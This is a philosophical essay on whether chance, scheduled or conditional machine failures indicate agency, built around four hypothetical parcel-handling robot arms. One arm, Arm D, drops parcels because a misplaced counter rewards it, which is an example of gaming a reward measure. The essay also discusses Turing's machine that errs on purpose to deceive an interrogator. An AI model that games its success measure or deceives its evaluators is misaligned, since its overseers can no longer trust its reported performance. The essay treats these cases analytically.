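# Whether Random or Scheduled Malfunction Shows Agency in Machines

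## What malfunction, chance, schedule and agency mean

A machine malfunctions when its behaviour departs from what its makers specified or its users expect, whatever the cause. The departure may happen by chance, at fixed times or under particular conditions, and it may also serve some end. Philosophers, safety engineers and researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) have all worked on parts of the question of whether the rate or pattern of a machine's failures can show that it acts on its own intentions, or only that someone built in noise or a timer.

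One example can show how the different terms used for malfunction, chance, schedule and agency relate. Four robot arms in a warehouse lift parcels from a conveyor belt and set them on carts. Each arm drops 1% of its parcels.

- Arm A drops every 100th parcel.
- Arm B drops each parcel with probability 0.01, independently of what happens to the others.
- Arm C drops every parcel that weighs more than 20 kg, and such parcels make up 1% of its load.
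- Arm D drops a parcel when doing so brings it sooner to its quota, and stops when that advantage disappears.

Suppose the warehouse's counter credits Arm D with a parcel as soon as the arm lifts it, and one parcel in a hundred sits so badly in the grip that the arm has to move slowly. Dropping that parcel doesn't lower the arm's count, and it frees the arm for the next lift. The engineers then move the counter to the carts, so that only parcels that arrive there count. Dropping a badly gripped parcel no longer helps the arm's count, and Arm D holds on to its parcels, while the other three arms go on dropping theirs. Moving the counter is an intervention, a deliberate change to a system's situation that lets the engineers see whether its behaviour changes.

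Amazon runs a fleet of arms of this general kind under the name Robin. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes them in detail. Each arm takes packages from an unsorted pile on a belt and places them on mobile robots. Its inputs are images from a colour camera that points straight down, depth images, and some data about the workstation. A pick consists of a point in space, an orientation of the tool at that point, and a choice of which suction cups to switch on. A small learned model estimates how likely each candidate pick is to succeed, software ranks the candidates, and the arm carries out the first one that passes checks for reach and collisions. If a package falls after the arm has lifted it, Amazon calls this a "holding failure".

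Such an arm is a narrow system, with one task, a limited set of inputs and a limited set of permitted actions. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak, 2025) gives the example of a program that regulates the cooling of a data centre but could not put together a music playlist. It also counts the large language models behind chatbots as narrow. A parcel arm is narrow in a much tighter sense, since an engineer can list everything it senses and every kind of motion it makes. Robin's ranking software uses only the current scene and keeps no memory of earlier picks, so it could not by itself produce drops that depend on a running count, as Arm A's do, or on progress towards a quota, as Arm D's do. Weak suction would be enough to produce Arm C's drops.

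### One rate, four arms

The deviation rate is the share of occasions on which a system departs from its expected behaviour, here the number of drops divided by the number of parcels. In a run of 10,000 parcels, Arm A drops exactly 100. Arm B drops 100 on average, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, so roughly 95% of such runs have between 80 and 120 drops. Arm C drops 100 if 1% of the parcels are heavy, and more if that share rises. Arm D drops 100 if one parcel in a hundred is badly gripped and the counter stays where it is.

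All four arms therefore have a deviation rate of 1%, exactly or on average. The rate is the number of drops divided by the number of parcels, so it leaves out the order and circumstances of the drops. One hundred drops can be arranged among 10,000 parcels in about 6.5 × 10²⁴¹ ways, all of which give a rate of 1%. Statistical tests on the order of the drops can tell some of the arms apart, but they need the full record.

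Even the failure rate depends on how the record was compiled. One of the sets of past picks that Amazon's engineers used to train Robin's model contains 335,226 successes and 59,646 failures, a failure share of about 15%. That share is higher than the fleet's actual failure rate. Failures are far less common than successes in ordinary operation, so the engineers oversampled them to give the model enough to learn from.

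### What counts as a failure

Whether a drop is a malfunction depends on what somebody required of the arm. *Failures and Failure Classification*, a set of safety engineering lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the example of a shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds, so a valve that takes 16 has failed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. It adds that a system can comply with its specification and still do something its users find unacceptable, because the specification described the function badly, and concludes that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

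Such a dispute could arise over two of the arms. If the purchase contract limits Arm C to 20 kg, the heavier parcels should never have reached it, and the manufacturer will deny that the arm failed. If the written requirement for Arm D was to fill its quota as the counter measured it, Arm D met the requirement despite its drops. Those drops are malfunctions only by the standard of what the warehouse expected but neglected to write down.

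### Kinds of failure

A random failure occurs with some probability on each occasion, independently of the others, as with Arm B. *Random Failure*, an entry in the International Association of Drilling Contractors' IADC Lexicon, says that nobody can predict a single failure with certainty, but the failure rate may be predictable, and engineers can use it in calculations. Random hardware failures usually result from wear. The international safety standard IEC 61508, quoted by Lundteigen and Rausand, restricts the term "random hardware failure" to failures that occur at a random time and result from physical degradation. The probability of failure need not stay constant. An arm with an ageing suction cup would behave like Arm B, except that its probability of failure would gradually rise from 0.01.

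Arm A shows a scheduled failure, one fixed by a count, a clock or a date, whether or not anyone meant it. Arm C shows a conditional failure, which occurs whenever the input or situation has a certain feature. Safety engineers would class many failures of both kinds as systematic failures. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, defines the term as a failure "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which people can eliminate only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or something similar. Suppose a designer chose too weak a pump for Arm C. The arm lifts thousands of light parcels without trouble, then drops the first heavy one and every heavy one after it until someone replaces the pump.

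A conditional failure can look random to an observer. Lundteigen and Rausand observe that if the triggering condition occurs at random, one can argue that the failures do too. Arm C's failures would look random to someone without a scale, because heavy parcels arrive in no particular order. In real warehouses, a package's mass and how that mass is distributed inside it are among the things that Robin's perception system has trouble estimating, according to Li and colleagues.

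Arm B's drops, for their part, may be less random than they look. If software decides on them, they are probably pseudorandom, which means that a fixed rule produces them but they look random to anyone who does not know the rule. A simple rule of this kind starts from a number x₀, the seed, and computes each further number from the previous one:

xₙ₊₁ = (a·xₙ + c) mod m

Here a, c and m are constants, and "mod m" means the remainder after division by m. The arm lets go whenever xₙ is smaller than m/100. With well-chosen constants, the sequence visits every whole number from 0 to m − 1 before it repeats, so the arm drops 1% of its parcels, in an order that looks haphazard to a casual observer. For cryptography, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says a generator's output must also be unpredictable to anyone who does not know the seed.

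*Pseudorandom*, another NIST glossary entry, makes the definition depend on what the observer can see. The outcome is deterministic, but effectively random as long as the inner workings of the process stay "hidden from observation". An engineer who has Arm B's rule and seed could list next year's drops today, so for her Arm B's schedule is as strict as Arm A's.

Planned noise is variation that designers put into a system on purpose, at a rate they set. For example, a warehouse might have Arm B drop one parcel in a hundred to test the net beneath it. Chatbots also have planned noise. Rehak attributes the variation in ChatGPT's output to random parameters that its developers deliberately built in.

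Arm D fits none of these descriptions well. Its failures are, strictly speaking, conditional, because it drops a parcel whenever a certain feature of the situation is present, but that feature concerns what the drop will bring about. Arm C's condition depends only on the parcel's weight, whereas Arm D's also depends on where the engineers have mounted the counter.

### Whose plan, and whose purpose

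Three questions about a pattern of failures are easy to confuse: whether anybody planned it, who planned it, and whether the machine itself pursues anything by failing. The pattern alone does not answer even the first question, because each arm could have behaved as it did with or without a plan.

| Arm | An origin that nobody planned | An origin that somebody planned |
|---|---|---|
| A | A programming error that resets the pump on every 100th cycle | A saboteur's counter |
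| B | A worn suction cup | Noise that engineers added to test the net |
| C | A pump too weak for heavy parcels | A cut-out that protects the motor from overload |
| D | Trial-and-error training that rewarded lifts and ignored arrivals | A rule that a programmer wrote to flatter the figures |

If a malfunction was planned, it remains to be shown who planned it. David Tinley, a contract employee, designed computer programs for Siemens at a site in Monroeville, Pennsylvania. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania, in *Siemens Contract Employee Gets Jail Time for Intentionally Damaging Computers* (2019), he inserted logic bombs into them between about 2014 and May 2016. A logic bomb is hidden code that does damage once some condition is met, and Tinley's made the programs malfunction after a certain date. Siemens did not know the cause and called on Tinley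 to fix the malfunctions. A federal court sentenced him to six months in prison and a fine of $7,500. Tinley intended these scheduled failures, so they can be explained without supposing that the programs had aims of their own.

Engineers have long included this kind of ownership in their classifications of faults. Avižienis and colleagues classify human-made faults by the objective of the person who caused them. Malicious faults, such as "logic or timing bombs", come from someone who means to do harm. The rest are either mistakes the person didn't know they were making or deliberate decisions that turned out badly, often trade-offs made for the sake of performance or cost. The scheme has no separate class for faults that serve the failing machine's own aims. The closest they come is a remark about unexpected future challenges, which mentions the "emergent properties" of HAL, the computer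 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, rejected the view that all machines are purposeful and separated the question of whether a machine itself pursues anything from its designer's purpose. A roulette wheel is designed to be purposeless. A clock serves its designer's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement is not directed towards any final condition. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism corrects its course using signals from the target, and they called such a machine intrinsically purposeful. Arm B resembles the roulette wheel and Arm A the clock. Arm D is closer to the torpedo, because whether it drops depends on whether a drop still leads to the quota.

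Finding a human plan behind a machine's behaviour does not by itself show that the machine pursues nothing. Engineers built the torpedo to hit ships, and its steering is also directed at the ship.

Rosenblueth and colleagues counted behaviour as purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed towards a goal, and they conceded that "may be interpreted" is vague. The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked their criteria at length, and Rosenblueth and Wiener complained in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that he objected to almost everything in their original paper.

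### A minimal definition of agency

Agency, in a minimal sense, is the capacity to pursue goals and adjust one's actions when circumstances change. An intention is a state that directs behaviour towards a particular outcome. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) gives a similarly minimal definition of an agent as an entity that belongs to a larger system and has perception, action and goal-directedness. It describes this definition as very weak because any goal counts.

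By this modest definition, all four arms may already qualify as agents when they are working properly. An arm like Robin's chooses its next pick again each time the pile changes, and the choice serves the goal of moving parcels. The dispute about malfunction is therefore only about whether the drops are also part of pursuing a goal.

Many philosophers require more of an agent than the minimum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard conception, on which an agent must be capable of intentional action, and a standard theory, which adds that mental states such as desires, beliefs and intentions must cause the action in the right way. In 2009, Barandiaran and colleagues dropped the requirement for mental states but required that an agent maintain itself by metabolism. This definition includes bacteria but excludes present machines. Rehak requires an intention of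 one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a possible alternative outcome, a moment of conscious decision and ultimately responsibility. He denies that AI systems have agency in any meaningful sense. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) notes that writers on AI mostly use looser conditions than those for human agency. However, *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires five separate elements. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) reports that the literature has no agreed definition of agency.

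Much of the disagreement about machines is about what justifies attributing mental states to them. Instrumentalists such as Daniel Dennett hold that it is appropriate to credit a system with beliefs and desires when doing so helps to predict what it does, and there is no obvious reason not to treat a parcel arm this way. Realists hold that the system must also have the right internal states with the right content. A realist could predict every drop by Arm D from its quota and still not know whether the arm had an intention.

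## Philosophical arguments about chance and the will of machines

If Arm B's drops are truly random, nothing that happened beforehand determines whether it will drop the next parcel. Some people see this openness as free will. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing described a digital computer "with a random element", whose instructions include throwing a die, or running some equivalent electronic process, and storing the number that comes up. He wrote that people sometimes describe such a machine as having free will, but that he would not use the phrase himself.

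### Turing's roulette wheel and the digits of π

Turing returned to the subject in a 1951 radio talk, which the philosopher Diane Proudfoot examines in a chapter on his view of free will. He said that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, yet the behaviour of a programmed computer is completely determined. He did not claim to know whether people really have free will or only feel as if they do, but he held that in either case a machine that imitates a brain must appear to have it. He suggested making the machine's behaviour depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. He added that this was not really necessary, because it is not difficult to design a machine whose behaviour looks random to anyone who does not know how it is built.

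His example was a machine that takes its choices from the digits of π. A parcel arm could do the same by reading the decimals two at a time, one pair for each parcel, and letting go whenever the pair is 00. The value of π would then determine every drop. The pairs begin 14, 15, 92, 65, and the first 00 is the 154th, so the arm would carry 153 parcels safely and drop the next one. In the long run it would drop about 1% of parcels, since the hundred possible pairs turn up about equally often in the decimals computed so far.

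Turing concluded that observing a machine does not normally show whether it has a random element. An engineer with a record of the arm's drops could try one rule after another, and if she happened to try the digits of π, she could predict the next drop. A long run of correct predictions would convince her that the arm follows that rule. But if every rule she tried failed, she could not conclude that the arm follows none, because there are always more rules to try.

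The example also makes it hard to see how randomness could amount to a will. Suppose one arm runs on π and another on radium, and nobody watching can tell them apart. If the radium gave the second arm a will, observers would see no difference in what the arm did.

According to Proudfoot, Turing proposed a further use of chance in a machine's "education". The machine would carry a tape with a random series of 0s and 1s and use it whenever it had to make a choice. An experimenter could fake some of the entries to steer the machine's development. If he faked ten, about one machine in 1,024 with a truly random tape would develop just as well, because ten random digits have a 1/2¹⁰ chance of matching the ten he chose.

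### Mistakes made on purpose

Turing also considered a machine that makes mistakes on purpose. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Perfect arithmetic would give the machine away, so a machine programmed for the game would introduce mistakes "in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". He thought a mechanical fault would probably appear as an unsuitable choice of mistake.

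One of Turing's specimen exchanges contains such a mistake. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, the witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621 instead of 105721. Forgetting to carry a 1 into the hundreds column would give this answer. Turing does not comment on the mistake, and a reader cannot tell from the answer alone whether the witness is a careless person, a machine imitating one, or a machine with a faulty adder.

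Turing distinguished errors of functioning from errors of conclusion. In an error of functioning, a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave in a way its designers did not intend. An error of conclusion can arise only when the machine's output has a meaning, as when it types a false equation while every part works properly. A worn suction cup on Arm B causes errors of functioning. The drops of a trained Arm D are not errors of functioning, because no part of the arm is broken.

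### Was Turing an indeterminist?

Some writers, including Aaronson and Lloyd, have read Turing as holding that earlier events do not determine what the mind does, and that this indeterminism solves the problem of free will. An early unpublished essay, "Nature of Spirit", gives this reading some support. In it, Turing wrote that science could no longer hope to know the exact state of atoms and electrons, so the theory that our actions are predestined breaks down. He thought that a will acts on atoms in the brain and that the rest of the body amplifies the effect. The astronomer Arthur Eddington held a similar view in *The Nature of the Physical World*, which Turing borrowed from his school library for a total of nearly three months.

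Proudfoot argues that Turing's later writings do not support the indeterminist reading. They contain no clear reference to uncaused events and make no serious use of the notion of spirit. A parenthetical remark from 1950 suggests that he did not think a random element was enough for free will. Above all, he said in 1951 that apparent randomness would be enough. If a fully determined machine using the digits of π serves as well as one using radium, his answer to the problem of free will cannot be indeterminism.

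She also explains why a roulette wheel would not give a machine the power to choose otherwise. A machine with a wheel could have behaved differently, but only because the wheel might have stopped somewhere else.

Proudfoot attributes to Turing a view on which free will resembles colour instead of depending on indeterminism. An object is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions, even though its particles have no colour. Similarly, a machine has free will if it appears to have it to suitable observers in suitable conditions, even if its program determines everything it does. Proudfoot is extending Turing's view that intelligence depends partly on the observer. The suitable observer of a learning machine is a teacher who has trained it and does not know its inner workings.

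Copeland argues instead that the machine that runs on π matters because a deterministic machine can convincingly imitate a partly random brain, though its appearance of free will is a sham. Proudfoot replies that Turing was willing to say that a machine had "originated something" if its program led it to do something interesting that nobody had anticipated. Turing's standard does go beyond imitation, but it also requires more than surprise, since a parcel falling at random is unexpected but not interesting.

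### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, one of the three who had called the target-seeking torpedo purposeful, warned in *Science* that machines that learn may develop strategies nobody foresaw, and do so fast enough to baffle their programmers (*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, 1960). According to *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004), Wiener thought that machines had become effective and even dangerous because they had some capacity for thinking and communication.

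The computer scientist Arthur Samuel answered in the same journal on 16 September 1960. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he denied that a machine has a will and wrote that nothing comes out of it that has not been put in, "barring of course, an infrequent case of malfunctioning". Any intentions a machine seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel still had a low opinion of Wiener's warnings when he later commented on another of Wiener's papers. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he praised that paper as level-headed and contrasted it with Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

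Samuel's exception means that a malfunction is the machine behaviour least likely to show a will. A machine's behaviour expresses the programmer's intentions until wear or a loose wire interferes with them, and the fault puts no other intentions in their place.

The trained Arm D is harder for Samuel to classify. Its engineers trained it with a reward for lifting parcels, but it drops some of them. He could call the drops a malfunction that nobody intended, or he could trace them to the reward and call them a subsidiary intention derived from the engineers' own. Neither description gives the arm a will, and he could apply one or the other to any failure. No record of failures could therefore be evidence against his view, which depends on what he was willing to describe as having been put into the machine.

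Turing had accepted the first half of this position in 1951, saying that a machine can only do what we order it to do and that anything else would be a mechanical fault. But he saw no need to assume that people know what their orders will lead to, so he was inclined to credit the machine with some originality. He and Samuel could have agreed on every fact about how Arm D came to drop parcels and still disagreed about whether the drops were the arm's own doing.

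### The luck objection

Turing did not say why he would not describe a machine with a random element as having free will. The usual reason is called the luck objection. Suppose the decay of a radium atom determines whether Arm B releases a parcel.

1. With the parcel in its grip, the arm may hold it or drop it, and everything that has happened so far is compatible with both.
2. An agent controls which of two things happens only if something about the agent, such as its goals or its assessment of the situation, settles the matter.
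3. Here the decay settles the matter, and the arm's goals and assessment would have been the same either way.
4. So the arm does not control whether it drops the parcel.
5. If an agent does not control an outcome, it does not bring the outcome about by its own will.
6. So the arm does not drop the parcel by its own will.

In a version known as the replay argument, the same moment is replayed 10,000 times from exactly the same starting point. The arm drops the parcel in about 100 of the replays and holds it in the rest. Since the arm is the same at the start of every replay, no fact about it can explain the difference.

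Philosophers developed the objection with people in mind. *Free will is compatible with randomness* (Calude, Kroon and Poznanovic, 2016) quotes A. J. Ayer, who thought it irrational to hold someone morally responsible for a choice that was a matter of chance, and Robert Nozick, who compared random acts to uranium 238 emitting an alpha particle.

A matching difficulty arises if the past does settle the outcome. The drop then follows from the laws of nature and events from before anyone built the arm, and it is hard to see what the arm itself contributed. If both arguments succeeded, nobody would ever act of their own will, so anyone who believes that people do has to reject at least one.

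Those who reject the luck objection usually attack step 2. Even if step 2 is true, the objection shows only that chance adds nothing to an agent's control. A machine whose behavior is partly random may still be an agent for other reasons. If Arm D had a slight random tremor, the parcels it dropped because of the tremor would not be its doing, but the ones it dropped for the sake of its quota still might be.

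### Chance inside a memory

One reply to the objection is a working model of an agent that uses chance to think. In projective simulation, a design for learning machines, the agent's memory is a network of clips, which are short fragments of past experience. A perception excites one clip, and the excitation jumps from clip to clip, each time with a certain probability, until it reaches one that triggers an action. If the action is rewarded, the jumps that led to it become more probable. The agent also creates new clips by randomly varying and combining old ones, so it can simulate episodes that never happened.

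A parcel arm could have a small memory of this kind. Suppose the clip for a loose grip leads to two others, "carry slowly" and "let go", each with a weight of 1, so the arm takes each route half the time. Each reward adds 1 to the weight of the route that led to it. If the arm is rewarded eight times for letting go, the weight of "let go" rises to 9, and the arm will then let go nine times out of ten.

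Defenders of the model admit that nobody can explain why a particular jump went one way and not the other, but they argue that the action is still the agent's own because the probabilities result from the agent's past actions and their outcomes. In the replay argument, the agent is a point with a single chance event attached, whereas in the model each jump is part of a long internal process. They add that a replay may not be well defined because real agents are affected by their surroundings. For example, a cosmic ray might strike the agent in one run and not in another.

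The point about cosmic rays is weak because the replay argument requires only two runs with the same surroundings and different outcomes, which the model allows. The appeal to history is stronger, but it supports less than its defenders want. The arm's past explains why it lets go nine times out of ten, but not why it held on to this parcel and let go of the next, and the luck objection is about that difference.

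The defenders also grant that an agent running on pseudorandom numbers would behave much the same in most situations. If so, the learning makes the difference, and true chance is unnecessary. If the counter is moved to the carts, a learning arm stops being rewarded for letting go and its weights gradually shift towards carrying, whereas an Arm B that runs on radium has no weights to shift.

### Choosing with the help of a random device

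Calude and colleagues defend a two-stage definition of free choice. First, at least two options must really be open to the agent in its situation. Second, the agent must have full control over which one it chooses. They illustrate the second condition with a coin. You can intentionally flip a coin, and it may well land heads, but you cannot intentionally get heads, so you cannot freely choose to get heads.

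They then ask how randomness could take control away. In their view it does not float around and impose itself on people. A device produces it, and an agent uses the device in one of four ways:

- The agent runs the device and ignores the result.
- The agent looks at the result and then makes up its own mind.
- The agent lets a first result determine whether a second one will make the decision.
- The agent adopts whatever the device produces.

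The first two uses leave the agent in control. In the last two, the device may make the decision, but Calude and colleagues compare this with asking a friend to decide. If you stay free when you hand a decision to a friend, you also stay free when you hand it to a device. If you lose your freedom, it is because you handed the decision over, not because the device is random.

They also say that "pure randomness" is an empty notion, because mathematicians have proved that every sequence of 0s and 1s contains some correlations. They use "randomness" to mean a lack of pattern in the results, and even a completely fixed sequence can lack pattern. They are right about randomness in this sense, but the luck objection applies if nothing about the agent settles a particular outcome, however much pattern the whole series of outcomes has.

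The comparison with a friend works for an agent that already has control and decides to give some of it up. Arm B's radium is part of its mechanism rather than something it consults, and nothing else in the arm could override the radium, so none of the four cases describes Arm B.

The definition also treats the two indistinguishable arms differently, which is odd. Calude and colleagues think that determinism almost certainly rules out free will in their sense, because it leaves only one option open. The arm that runs on π therefore fails the first condition, while the arm that runs on radium meets it but fails the second. An observer outside the warehouse could not tell which condition either arm had failed.

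### Do only organisms harness chance?

Noble and Noble (2025), in *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent*, give chance a much larger role. They hold that responsible agency belongs to living things, which harness chance at every level, from the channels in cell membranes to decisions in the brain. One of their examples is the immune system, which randomly mutates the genes for its antibodies at a high rate, after which cells whose antibodies bind well to an invader multiply. They argue that even algorithms that include randomness cannot replicate this use of chance.

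Programs can do something similar. Projective simulation generates variations by chance and strengthens those that lead to a reward. Turing recommended searching for the solution to a problem by choosing numbers at random, and compared this with evolution. If organisms differ from such programs, it must be in how many levels they do this at and how those levels work together. Noble and Noble stress these features, and they accept that a machine that reproduced them could become a responsible agent. Their claim is therefore about the machines people build now, and they would need to say how many levels are enough.

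They also describe the choices of living things as unpredictable even in principle. Turing's example shows that this doesn't help someone who has only a record of behaviour, because an arm controlled by the digits of π is predictable in principle but its drops look just as irregular.

### Breaking ties

Sometimes an agent must choose between two options with equally good reasons for each. Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, argue that how humans make such choices separates them from present AI. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who imagines someone torn between becoming a philosopher and becoming a trapeze artist. After weighing everything, this person could flip a coin, though that seems a poor way to choose a career. She could also go over her reasons again, or make her secret love of sequins her reason for choosing the trapeze. Chang would call the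 love of sequins a voluntarist reason, one that the agent creates by an act of will.

AI systems break ties differently. Swanepoel and Corks describe a group of neural networks that vote on whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat, and the vote is split equally. Designers have given such systems four kinds of tie-breaker:

| Method | How it might settle a tie between dog and cat |
|---|---|
| Logic | Choose dog if dogs were more common in the training data |
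| Mathematics | Compare how confident the networks were, or find the most similar known image |
| Arbitrary rule | Choose the answer of the network with the lowest index number |
| Randomness | Draw a random number for each network and choose the highest |

An arbitrary rule breaks the same tie the same way every time, while a random draw may not. Swanepoel and Corks conclude that none of the four methods amounts to willing a reason, so AI lacks this hallmark of agency.

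Chang's tie arises only when no further reasons remain, so the first two methods do not really address it. Two animals may have equal votes while the confidence figures still favour one, which gives a further reason to choose it. When there is no such reason, only the arbitrary rule and the random draw can settle the tie, and people use both for small decisions. A random choice in a tie is therefore no evidence that the chooser lacks agency.

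As an example of an important decision, Swanepoel and Corks describe a manager who has to choose between two equally good candidates. She makes one candidate's membership of a debating club her reason for hiring him. A program could also give debating club membership extra weight and apply that weight consistently from then on. They would answer that the program has no sense of itself, and they end by quoting a philosopher who reserves words such as "think" and "want" for beings that have an "I". At this point, their argument depends on self-consciousness rather than on how a machine breaks ties.

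### Free will without unpredictability

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes three conditions for free will. The system must be an intentional agent, one that acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities to choose from. And its intentional states must cause its actions, in the sense of making the difference to them. List argues that we should ask whether a system meets these conditions, rather than whether it is unpredictable or its algorithms are indeterministic. He counts a system as meeting them if the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as doing so, an approach he develops from Dennett's intentional stance.

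On List's view, what is possible depends on the level of description, so a program that follows a fixed course can still meet the second condition. The pseudorandom version of Arm B has a seed and a rule that together leave only one possible next move. Described more coarsely, as an arm gripping a parcel, it may either hold or drop the parcel, because many different internal states fit that description. List holds that the coarser possibilities are the ones that matter for choice. A die also has alternatives in this sense, so the second condition alone does little to distinguish agents from other things.

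The third condition is more demanding. List says that a mental state makes the difference to an action if the agent would not have performed the action without that state, and would also have performed it with that state in other similar circumstances. He gives the example of someone who raises an arm to vote yes and would have kept it down without the intention to vote yes.

Arm B's drops fail this test because they would occur at the same rate whatever goals the arm had. Arm D's drops may pass, because when the arm has a bad grip on a lifted parcel, it lets go if it represents the parcel as already counted and holds on if it represents it as not yet counted.

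List adds a restriction that makes Arm D's case doubtful. One can describe a chess computer as choosing the best move or, equally well, as mapping each position to the next. Since the simpler description is adequate, he would not credit the chess computer with free will, nor would he credit a thermostat. If a programmer wrote Arm D's rule in a single line, that line is enough to explain every drop, without any mention of choice. But describing Arm D in terms of goals may be the only practical option if the rule emerged from training and nobody can state it.

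Awkwardly, this means that if engineers later worked out the trained arm's rule and wrote it on a card, the arm would no longer count as having free will, even though its behaviour and parts had not changed. List can soften this by treating a good explanation as evidence of a real capacity, an option he mentions. The engineers would then learn from the rule that they had been wrong about the arm all along.

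On this account, predictability does not rule out agency. List dislikes alcohol, so his friends can predict what he will order in a restaurant, but the choice is still his. Likewise, a machine could fail in a perfectly regular way without that regularity ruling out its agency.

### Bluffing at a calculated rate

An agent can also have a good reason to be unpredictable. In poker, for example, a player should sometimes make what looks like a mistake, at a rate she can work out in advance.

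Two players compete for a pot of size P. The first player knows whether her hand is sure to win or sure to lose. The second player has a hand in between, and he doesn't know which hand she has. She may bet an amount B, and the bet is a bluff if she has the losing hand. He can then fold, which gives her the pot, or call, in which case he matches her bet and the better hand takes everything.

Let x be the share of her bets that are bluffs. If he calls, he gains P + B when she is bluffing and loses B when she is not. If he folds, he gains and loses nothing more. He is therefore indifferent between calling and folding when the average gain from calling is zero:

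x(P + B) − (1 − x)B = 0

Multiplying this out and collecting the terms in x gives

x(P + 2B) = B, so x = B/(P + 2B)

x is one third when the bet equals the pot (B = P), one quarter when it is half the pot, and two fifths when it is twice the pot.

Suppose the pot and the bet are both 100. If 40% of her bets are bluffs, he gains 0.4 × 200 − 0.6 × 100 = 20 on average by calling, so he should always call. If only 20% are bluffs, he loses 40 on average by calling, so he should always fold, and her winning hands earn her nothing beyond the pot. If one third are bluffs, he gains nothing on average by either calling or folding.

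The share is of her bets, not of all the hands she plays. If she gets winning and losing hands equally often and bets with every winning hand, she should bluff with half of the losing ones. That gives one bluff for every two honest bets.

A poker player needs to bluff unpredictably as well as at the right rate. If she bluffed on exactly every third bet, an observant opponent would soon call those bets and fold to the rest. She could avoid this by glancing at a watch before each losing hand and bluffing only if the second hand is in the first half of the minute. She then intends the policy, but the watch determines when she bluffs, much as a person can intend to flip a coin but cannot intend heads. This suggests a limit to the luck objection, because the bluffing is part of her plan even though chance settles whether she bluffs on a particular hand.

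The fact that a third of a machine's bets are bluffs is not enough to show that the machine has a strategy. It could bluff just as often, and in an equally irregular order, by following a printed table of numbers, with no information about the pot and no stake in winning it. Whoever compiled the table may have had a strategy, or may have copied the numbers from somewhere else.

Changing the size of the bet would help to distinguish the cases. A player who understands the game will bluff less often when she bets half the pot, whereas a machine with a single table will keep bluffing at a rate of one third. However, a machine whose table has a column for every bet size would also pass this test. The observer could then bring in an opponent who calls every bet. Bluffs always lose money against him, so a player trying to win as much as possible will stop bluffing once she notices that he always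 calls.

If the machine also stops bluffing, that is some evidence of a strategy, unless whoever compiled the table foresaw such an opponent. If it keeps bluffing, it may still have a strategy. At a bluffing rate of one third, its bets earn the same on average whether opponents call or fold, and a cautious player might prefer that guarantee to the risk of misjudging an opponent.

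## Criteria and measures for calling a machine an agent

Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed criteria for deciding whether to credit a machine with a strategy, as an observer must when the poker machine stops bluffing. Some criteria depend on what the observer knows and finds useful, while others are meant to depend only on the machine.

### Dennett's three stances

Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, an engineer predicts a parcel arm's movements from its materials and the laws of physics. Dennett called this "the standard laborious method of the physical sciences" (quoted in Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018, *Agents and Devices*). From the design stance, she assumes that the arm will do what its makers built it to do. From the intentional stance, she treats it as a rational agent and expects it to do what it believes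 will satisfy its desires.

A malfunction affects each stance differently. From the physical stance, nothing has gone wrong when a suction cup wears out, because the same physical laws apply to worn and new cups. An engineer who knows the state of the rubber can predict a drop as well as a lift.

From the design stance, a malfunction is a failed prediction. An observer who relies on the manual expects every parcel to arrive, and she has to go back to the physical stance to find out why one fell. The exception is a failure that somebody designed. Once she finds the saboteur's counter in Arm A, she can predict from the saboteur's design that the arm will drop every hundredth parcel.

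An observer who takes the intentional stance has more ways to explain a dropped parcel. She can suppose that the arm wanted to deliver the parcel but wrongly believed its grip was good, or that it wanted something else, such as to finish its quota quickly. She can also set aside beliefs and desires for the moment and attribute the drop to the pump. The quota explains which parcels Arm D drops, but no belief or desire predicts Arm B's drops better than a rate of one in a hundred.

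An observer can always invent a desire that fits a machine's behaviour. She could say that a robot arm that drops every hundredth parcel wants to do so, but this desire predicts nothing that the count did not already predict, so it gives her no reason to take the intentional stance. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises Dennett's position as roughly that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, only better and worse models of it.

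### Does agency disappear when we can predict?

Turing made intelligence depend partly on the observer in a 1948 report, which Proudfoot quotes. He wrote that how far we regard something as intelligent is determined "as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing itself. In his view, we feel little temptation to imagine intelligence in something if we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if there seems to be little underlying plan. One person might therefore think an object intelligent while another, who had found out the rules of its behaviour, did not.

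Arm A stops seeming like an agent on the first ground once someone counts to a hundred and finds the pattern, and Arm B fails on the second because its drops seem to follow no plan. The trained Arm D might look intelligent until someone notices the connection with the counter. Arm C might look intelligent too. A worker without a scale may notice that it drops large boxes more often than small ones, with puzzling exceptions, and suspect that it does so on purpose, when the cause is a weak pump.

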